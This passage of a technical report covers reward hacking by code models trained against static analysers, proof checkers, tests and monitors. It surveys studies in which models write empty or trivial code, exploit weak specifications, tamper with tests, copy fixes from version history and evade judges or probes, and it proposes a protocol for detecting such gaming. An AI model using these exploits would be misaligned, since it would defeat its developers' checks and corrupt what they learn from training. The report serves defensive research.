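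Peng and colleagues had already tested SafeCoder on a version of CodeLlama-7B. It halved the share of programs that worked, from 30.8 to 15.4 percent, and cut the share that both worked and were secure from 13.8 to 7.4 percent. They suspect the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. SafeCoder's original evaluation could not have shown this, because it measured functionality on ordinary programming problems and security on separate tasks. In that evaluation, functionality on HumanEval barely changed, and CodeQL rated 91 percent of the code secure, compared with 67 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

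An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows this trade-off. ProSec's training data includes examples that teach the model to keep writing normal code for normal tasks. With the usual mixture, training reduced the share of flagged programs from 41 to 25 percent, and the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved rose from 43 to 45 percent. With only a tenth of the normal-code examples, the share of flagged programs fell to about 6 percent, but the model solved only 12 to 15 percent of the problems.

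### Guarding against empty code

SecCoderX rewards a model with a learned vulnerability detector, but its protection against empty code would work equally well with a static analyser. SecCoderX runs no tests, so Wu and colleagues compared each new program with the one that the original model wrote for the same task. The reward is

$$R = F + V + L + V L (1 + S).$$

$F$ is 1 if the answer has the right format. $V$ is 2 if the detector judges the program secure, and 0 otherwise. $L$ depends on length: 1 if the program has between 30 percent fewer and 50 percent more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 outside those limits. $S$ measures how closely the structure of the program matches the original, from 0 to 1. Some examples, all in the right format:

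| Program | $V$ | $L$ | $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar length and structure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged insecure, similar length | 0 | 1 | Any | 2 |
| Judged secure, 40 percent shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

An empty program gets a much lower reward than an insecure program of normal length. So does a secure program that is 40 percent shorter than normal, even if the shorter version is better code.

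Wu and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward removed. Without the length term $L$, the average safety rate on the two benchmarks fell by 5.7 points and functionality rose by 0.8. Without the structure term $S$, safety rose by 2.0 points and functionality fell by 5.6. The structure term therefore helped to preserve working code, although the combined score for safe and working code was 0.5 points higher without it. If the length term had been preventing a collapse into empty programs, as expected, functionality should have fallen sharply without it, but it rose slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length term helped by keeping the model's search close to the original program, where a small change could fix the vulnerability.

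Neither term can detect drift. A program can have the right length and structure and still contain a bug that the detector misses.

### Weak specifications in Dafny

A model can also game a proof checker, even though the checker accepts a program only if it meets its specification on every possible input. Experiments with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, show that a model can exploit what the specification omits.

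In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a program and writes its specification. Verification alone is a poor reward for this task, because a specification that requires nothing of the result is true of any program and will pass. Yan and colleagues therefore also measured how strong each specification was, and separately counted those that verified and were stronger than the reference. This group grew with reinforcement learning, which is evidence of real progress that a pass rate alone could not have provided.

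In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) fixed the specifications in advance and had the model write the programs. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 618 competition-style tasks, without the penalty for straying from the original model. A program that verified earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. A separate check gave no reward to programs that altered the specification or disabled verification.

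On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, between 53 and 58 percent of the programs must have passed verification. Tan read some of them and found that many of the gains came from flaws in the tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 satisfied it. Another contained a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. The answers also became shorter and settled into repeated templates.

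The model had found the easiest programs that met the stated requirements. All of these proofs were valid, and the model had not interfered with the checker. But Tan logged only five tasks at each checkpoint, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from weak specifications.

Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks, and kept 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, did not give away too much, and were not trivial. On these, the average reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The filtered tasks were harder and required a different output format, so the lower scores do not measure how much the model had gamed the first set. In a later run, the model could make up to four attempts and see the checker's error messages between them. Its pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, which suggests that training against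 a sound checker can improve a model's real ability if the specifications are good enough.

Pulse in effect tests every program against the same specification, which requires only that the program have no manifest errors of certain types. This is much weaker than most of Tan's specifications. A procedure that always returns 0 would satisfy it for almost any task.

### How readily models exploit fixed checkers

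Training a model against a checker with a gap can teach it to exploit the gap, though it does not always do so. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of the same model on puzzles about trains. The model had to find a rule that explained which trains went east, for example that they all carried a red car. For one copy, a program checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle. Partway through training, that copy began to list the eastbound trains by name instead of stating a rule, and it did so more and more often. For the other copy, the program renamed the trains before checking the answer, which made such lists useless, and that copy hardly ever produced them.

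Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in released models trained with automatically checked rewards, including the GPT-5 family, but never in the GPT-4 family. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule. All the puzzles came from one benchmark, so the rates may not apply to code.

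Other experiments found much less gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately flawed checker. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. In one run, gaming grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this overstates deliberate exploitation, because many of the apparent hacks were real attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed tests missed. This is not very reassuring for someone training against Pulse, because drift consists of the same kind of unintended bug.

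A model's earlier training can greatly affect how often it exploits kinds of flaws it wasn't fine-tuned on. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When not asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 percent of the new flaws, and Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 percent.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied interference by having models solve arithmetic puzzles in an environment where they could also alter the puzzle or its test. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, keeping every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2 percent that had passed by cheating. After this, several models that had not learned to cheat before did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.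 One reached a cheating rate of 96 percent, although Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

An analyser used to filter training data keeps every program that passes, including the few that pass for the wrong reason. If the same analyser then provides the reward for reinforcement learning, training can amplify whatever the model learned from those programs.

Most of these experiments used small models, and current ones are far more capable. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems mostly found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and act on that reasoning. Infer's public documentation describes many of its limits, so a capable model could have learned about them before training against Infer began.

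### Is a fixed checker harder to game than a learned one?

Unlike Infer's, a learned scorer's verdicts can depend on any feature of the text, including features unrelated to quality. Once developers have disabled the comments that hide reports, nothing a model writes in a comment can change Infer's verdict. Reinforcement learning is efficient at finding the irrelevant features that change a learned scorer's verdict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared checkers for mathematical answers and found that some trained ones judged answers more accurately than untrained models but were easier to hack during reinforcement learning. A learned scorer's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist hacking during training.

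Developers can also examine and repair a fixed checker more easily than a learned scorer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing checkers on many automatically generated answers to find defects before training starts. Once fixed, a defect stays fixed, and the experiment by Helff and colleagues shows that closing one gap can remove the shortcut it allowed. Repairing a learned scorer requires retraining, which may introduce new weaknesses elsewhere.

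The argument for learned scorers is their breadth. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a fixed verifier replaces a complicated goal with a crude test, and that learned models are much more flexible. A learned scorer may penalise an empty program, a useless answer or an unfamiliar kind of bug without a rule for each. A fixed analyser makes the same mistake every time, so a model that finds a gap can keep exploiting it.

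Wu and colleagues' results seem to favour the learned scorer, but they do not show that it was harder to game. SecCoderX raised safety on both benchmarks for all three models, while the two methods based on static analysers lowered it on CWEval for all three. However, SecCoderX also used reinforcement learning and protected functionality with its length and structure terms, so its scorer may not explain the difference. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would involve training the same model on the same tasks with each kind of scorer.

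On this evidence, a fixed symbolic checker is harder to fool about the errors it checks for, but easier to avoid. Pulse should reliably report an obvious null dereference even if the model tries to argue that the code is safe. It gives no protection against a model that writes less code or makes other kinds of mistakes, so it is more suitable as a small penalty alongside tests than as the main reward.

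## Testing for gaming and reducing it

A fall in Pulse reports can mean that the model has stopped writing certain bugs, or that it now writes bugs Pulse misses. To find out which, developers need an independent bug-finding method that they never use in training, and measurements from before training to compare with.

### A test protocol

1. Set aside tasks that the model never trains on, most of them requiring manual memory management. Freeze the prompts, the sampling settings, the version of Infer and the build.
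2. Sample the same number of programs per task before training, at regular points during it, and at the end. Do the same for a control model that trains on the same tasks with the test reward alone.
3. For every program, record whether it compiles, how many tests it passes, how long it is and how often it allocates memory. Run Pulse and record its outcome.
4. Run the independent checks on every program that compiles, including those without reports.
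5. Merge the findings into one list of distinct bugs. Mark each bug as reported or unreported by Pulse, and note whether it belongs to a type that Pulse looks for.

The control model matters because training on tests alone can also change how many bugs a model writes, as Yao and colleagues found. Without a control, developers might attribute that change to the analyser. Test passes and code length show whether the model has just started writing less code.

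No single check is enough for step 4:

| Check | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers with fuzzing | Real failures on inputs that the tests don't try | Misses rare paths |
| Bounded model checker | Every input, for a limited number of loop steps | Reports failures on inputs that the task forbids |
| Second static analyser | Cheap coverage of every sample | May share Pulse's blind spots |
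| Human review of a random subsample | Bugs of any type, including wrong behaviour | Slow, and reviewers disagree |

The fuzzer and the model checker can start from the same reviewed caller as Pulse, which limits them to inputs the task allows. Developers can also make `malloc` fail at random during fuzzing, since many leaks and null dereferences occur only after a failed allocation.

A second analyser isn't a fully independent check on the first. Lunghi and colleagues found that when they used Semgrep's alerts to guide a model, Bandit's alerts fell too. They treat this as weak evidence of safer code, because the two tools share rules for the most common patterns in the study's benchmarks.

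Human reviewers need a narrow question. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether each of 50 programs was secure, and they agreed on only 33. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two doctoral students judged whether generated changes to open-source projects implemented the intended fix or feature, and always agreed. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), each task targeted one type of weakness, and reviewers decided only whether it was present. For Pulse, a reviewer could look for leaks in one sample and null dereferences in another, without knowing which stage of training each program came from.

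Language models can help choose which programs to review, but they cannot yet replace the review itself. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the best model as of January 2026 scored 63 percent at detecting reward hacks when given several records of agents' work together, and 45 percent when given one at a time. Newer models may do better, and giving them several answers at once should still help.

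### Why falling recall proves nothing

Suppose developers sample 1,000 programs at each stage, no program has more than one bug, and the checks together find every bug. Two training runs could end like this:

| | Reported by Pulse | Unreported | All bugs | Pulse's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| After run A | 12 | 120 | 132 | 9% |
| After run B | 12 | 170 | 182 | 7% |

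Pulse's recall fell sharply in both runs. In run A, it fell because the training worked. The model stopped writing most of the bugs that Pulse can detect, while the number of other bugs stayed the same. In run B, the number of reported bugs fell by 68, but the number of unreported bugs rose by 50. The total still fell, so a developer who looked only at the total might call run B a modest success. Only the number of unreported bugs clearly distinguishes the two runs.

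To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$, at the usual 5 percent significance level, developers need about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

programs at each stage. For unreported bugs in 12 and 17 percent of programs, $n$ is about 775. Real checks miss some bugs, which raises the number. If they found only half of the unreported ones, developers would be comparing 6 percent with 8.5 percent and would need about 1,700 programs per stage. Samples for the same task tend to contain the same bugs, so it is better to add tasks than to draw more samples for each.

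The overlap between two checks gives a rough estimate of how many bugs both missed. If fuzzing finds 60 unreported bugs, the model checker finds 50, and 25 are on both lists, the estimated total is $60 \times 50 / 25 = 120$. This assumes that the two methods find bugs independently, but an easy bug tends to turn up on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

Unreported bugs can also increase because the model writes longer programs or attempts tasks it used to fail. Comparing bugs per working program and per thousand lines between the trained model and the control would reveal most such cases.

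### Planting bugs in the model's code

If unreported bugs increase, developers will want to know whether the model is writing different types of bug or is writing code in which Pulse finds the old types harder to detect. They can test the second possibility by planting known bugs in programs from before and after training. This procedure is a suitable place for a leak:

```c
int record(int value) {
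    int *entry = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (!entry) return -1;
    *entry = value;
    audit(entry);       /* library call whose code Pulse lacks */
    free(entry);        /* delete this line to plant a leak */
    return 0;
}
```

Pulse should report the planted leak without the call to `audit`, but it reports nothing when the call is there, as in the earlier `missed_bug` example. A model that learned to add such calls would lower Pulse's recall on planted leaks, even if the model had never written a leak itself.

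Developers should start with programs that pass their tests and in which no check found a bug, then plant the same mix of bugs at each stage. About 80 planted bugs per stage are enough to detect a drop in the share Pulse finds from 80 percent before training to 60 percent afterwards. Detecting a drop to 70 percent takes about 290 per stage. Planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones, so these rates are useful only for comparing stages. Running the independent checks on the same programs would show whether their recall has changed too.

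Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, automated a similar test of static analysers. Their tool, LLM4SAST, has a language model add a bug to a program, repair one, or change the code without changing what it does. The tool then runs the new version to check that the change worked as intended, and compares the analyser's reports on the two versions. It found 66 faults in six analysers for Java and Rust, and their developers have confirmed or fixed 32 of them. One analyser kept reporting a use-after-free in a Rust program after the bug was gone.

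The most direct test for gaming may be to rewrite code without changing its behaviour. Developers could take programs in which Pulse reports no bugs, have another model rewrite them in a plain style, and run Pulse again. If Pulse now reports a bug and a sanitizer confirms that the original has it too, the original's style was hiding the bug from Pulse.

### Requiring tests to pass

If a clean report counts only when the tests pass, the model gets no reward for empty or broken programs. Such programs can be common. Lunghi and colleagues found that when one method repeatedly gave Semgrep's alerts to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of flagged programs fell from 74 to 1.4 percent. However, 52 percent of all its programs then drew no alerts but did not work.

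The protection depends on the quality of the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many coding tasks have tests that a wrong solution can pass. The main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. Rajan gave a language model each bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix, and had it try to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs, and counted the patch as wrong only if the results differed.

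Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches for 22.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8 percent, or 32 percent when it did not see part of the correct fix. The rate therefore depends on the attacking model as well as the tests, and a model can find more gaps in the tests as it improves during training. One patch applied the right behaviour only when it detected that a test was calling it. Some of the differing patches may be acceptable alternatives, but on 21.8 percent of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches gave a different result for a case that the bug report described, which is stronger evidence of a fault.

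Wrong patches also get into training data. Rajan checked 873 solutions that another team had used to train a coding model because the solutions passed their tests. Of the 873, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the task description, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong. No person checked those labels. Rajan also cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems, so weak tests may not always do much harm. Weak tests matter more when combined with Pulse, because a program that returns memorised answers needs little memory management and so has few chances to trigger a report.

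Auditing the tests for the 49 tasks cost only $14.36 in model fees, plus some computing time. Repairing the tests is harder. When a language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9 percent of those that gave a clear result also failed on the correct patch. A language-model judge was little help, since running the tests confirmed only 31 of its 61 checkable claims that a test blocked a wrong patch. Developers should run every new test on both a correct program and the wrong one it is meant to catch.

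The same audit supports planting errors as well as searching for exploits. Rajan altered the correct outputs for 40 science tasks in known ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, and ran the altered outputs through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and a language model's attacks had exposed none of them.

### Securing the checking run

Several 2026 reports on training coding agents describe models that found the answer in their working environment. In *Maco-RL*, models copied fixes from the project's version history or from old copies of the code in build folders. The developers removed these sources and restored the original test files before scoring. For *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers deleted all history after the starting version and blocked network access. They also had an agent search the environment for remaining leaks, repeating the search after each cleanup.

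In *One to More, More to One* (2026), the developers copy only the model's source changes into a fresh environment and run tests there that the model never had access to. Infer is best run in a similar way, with developers taking only the source files that the task allows the model to edit and combining them with their own headers, build files and Infer settings. Otherwise, an agent that controls the build could leave out a faulty file, and Infer would never analyse it. Together with turning off suppression comments, this blocks most of the ways a model could interfere with Pulse. The main drawback is that developers must rebuild the project outside the model's environment for every sample.

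Agents can still take shortcuts in a clean environment. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's actions and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. During training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts and the team adds them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

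| | All passes | Passes without a flagged shortcut | Passes with a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Trained with the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the first model. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and classified passes as clean, so any shortcuts it does not detect would count as real solutions. Separately checking a sample of the clean passes would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

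Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a combination of monitoring and later audits. During training on tasks that involve producing reports or spreadsheets, a judge model looked for attempts to exploit the grading and gave them no reward. Separate audits then looked for exploits that the judge had missed, and the team withdrew the affected tasks until it had repaired them. Because both checks rely on language models to detect gaming, they add running costs, and the model being trained might learn to deceive the judge.

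### Programs without a verdict

Programs that Infer cannot analyse are common enough to matter. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) found C and C++ files that would not compile, and others that contained no generated code. Lunghi and colleagues had to change an existing repair method to discard programs with invalid syntax, because they would otherwise have counted as clean.

Recording "no verdict" as a separate outcome takes almost no effort, but developers then have to choose a reward for it. Code that does not compile can get the lowest reward, because that is usually the model's fault. Timeouts and skipped procedures are harder to score, since the code may be correct. Developers could leave these samples out of the update, but they should then track their share of all samples. A growing share would suggest that the model is moving towards code Pulse can't analyse, and a small penalty would then be reasonable.

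### Penalising or discarding flagged samples

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of ways to use an imperfect checker. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The environment scored each solution by calling `run_tests()`, and a solution could replace that function with one that always passed. They repeated every setting ten times because results varied a good deal between runs.

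An earlier report on the same environment, *Steering RL Training*, found that the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training without a safeguard, it exploited the loophole in 79 percent of its answers. Penalising the exploits detected by a perfect monitor reduced this to almost zero, and the model learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole.

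Wong and colleagues then tried two realistic monitors: a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With a plain penalty from either, the model still learned to exploit the loophole in most runs. They also simulated weaker monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors because they follow no pattern.

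Nearly all of Pulse's errors follow a pattern, so even if it is right about 90 percent of programs before training, it may give less protection than an equally accurate monitor that makes random mistakes. For the same reason, developers cannot rely on accuracy measured before training. Four language-model judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it.

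The strength of the penalty also mattered. Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. With the strongest setting, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. *Steering RL Training* explains how a penalty can be too small. A hack that escaped the monitor earned 3.5 points, and one that the monitor caught earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, the average is

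$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 points for an ordinary wrong answer. The model therefore gains by cheating whenever it can't solve the problem. A memory bug is different, because it usually earns no extra reward by itself. A smaller penalty may be enough for Pulse, unless leaving out a check or a `free` helps the program pass its tests.

Developers can also discard flagged samples so that they don't affect the update, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the earlier report, which had only three runs per setting, hacking took hold in four runs with discarding and one with penalties, but discarding did slightly less harm to programming ability. Wong and colleagues found that discarding stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, but did not help with the judge. Pulse is like the judge in that both assess only the model's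 output. Discarding too many samples also shrinks the useful batch, which gives the few hacks that escape detection more influence on each update.

Easier tasks reduced hacking with or without a monitor. When the model could already solve about half of the problems, it learned the hack in 60 percent of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them when it could solve only a fifth of the problems. Hacking also began about 70 steps later with the easier tasks. A model that can earn its reward by solving the task has less to gain from a loophole, so developers could begin with tasks that the model can sometimes solve and add harder ones later. For Pulse, the easier tasks would still need enough memory management to produce reports.

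### Rotating or combining analysers

Using several analysers catches bugs that only one of them misses, but it takes more computing time and produces more false alarms, as the combinations tested by Lipp and colleagues showed. Developers could penalise a program only when two tools report the same bug, but this would exempt every bug that only one tool can find.

Rotation means choosing a different analyser, or different Pulse settings, for each batch. It makes the errors less predictable, which should make the checker more like the simulated monitors with random errors. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with static analysers. Rotation would not fix blind spots that all the tools share, and it would make the model's rewards vary for reasons unrelated to its code.

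A model that learns to evade one checker can also evade others. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same outputs. Adding more checkers of the same kind may therefore give less protection than expected. Pairing Pulse with a sanitizer would probably help more than pairing it with another static analyser.

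### Stopping early

In the earlier filter example, two rounds removed nearly all the detectable bugs, and further rounds made the code worse. *The Verification Horizon* shows a similar pattern in a real run. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of passes achieved without shortcuts fell sharply.

Stopping training before the model starts hacking the reward saves computing time but gives up whatever the model would have learned later. Developers can't tell when to stop from the reward or the number of Pulse reports, so they have to track the bugs that Pulse misses. Because hacking can become established within a few training steps, they should save the model often and run the less demanding checks on every saved version. If the number of missed bugs starts to rise, they can return to an earlier version and run the full protocol on it.

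A few extra bugs may be chance, particularly when developers look at many versions. With 1,000 programs per version and an average of 120 unreported bugs, sampling alone would move the count by about 10 in either direction. A rise to 130 would not justify stopping, but 150 or more in two successive versions would.

### Keeping one check out of training

The model can learn to satisfy any check that developers add to the reward, which makes that check's results less informative about the code. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training. Evidence from Wong and colleagues suggests that this check should also work differently from those in the reward, since judges outside training lost much of their accuracy too. If Pulse and sanitizers provide the reward, developers could keep the bounded model checker and human review for evaluation.

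The rule also has to cover indirect uses. Developers who use a check to filter training data or decide when to stop training are selecting models that satisfy it. They could, for example, use fuzzing to choose the stopping point and save the model checker for the final evaluation.

Holding back a check weakens the training signal, because training on it might have removed real bugs. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes a proposal, "Add, don't replace", for improving a model's behaviour without making its remaining faults harder to notice. Developers can do something similar with code by learning from the held-out check without training on it. If the check exposes a common bug that Pulse misses, they can add tasks and tests for that bug, describe the unknown function that hid it, or extend Pulse to detect it. They then need new tasks for the next evaluation, since the old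 ones have influenced the training.
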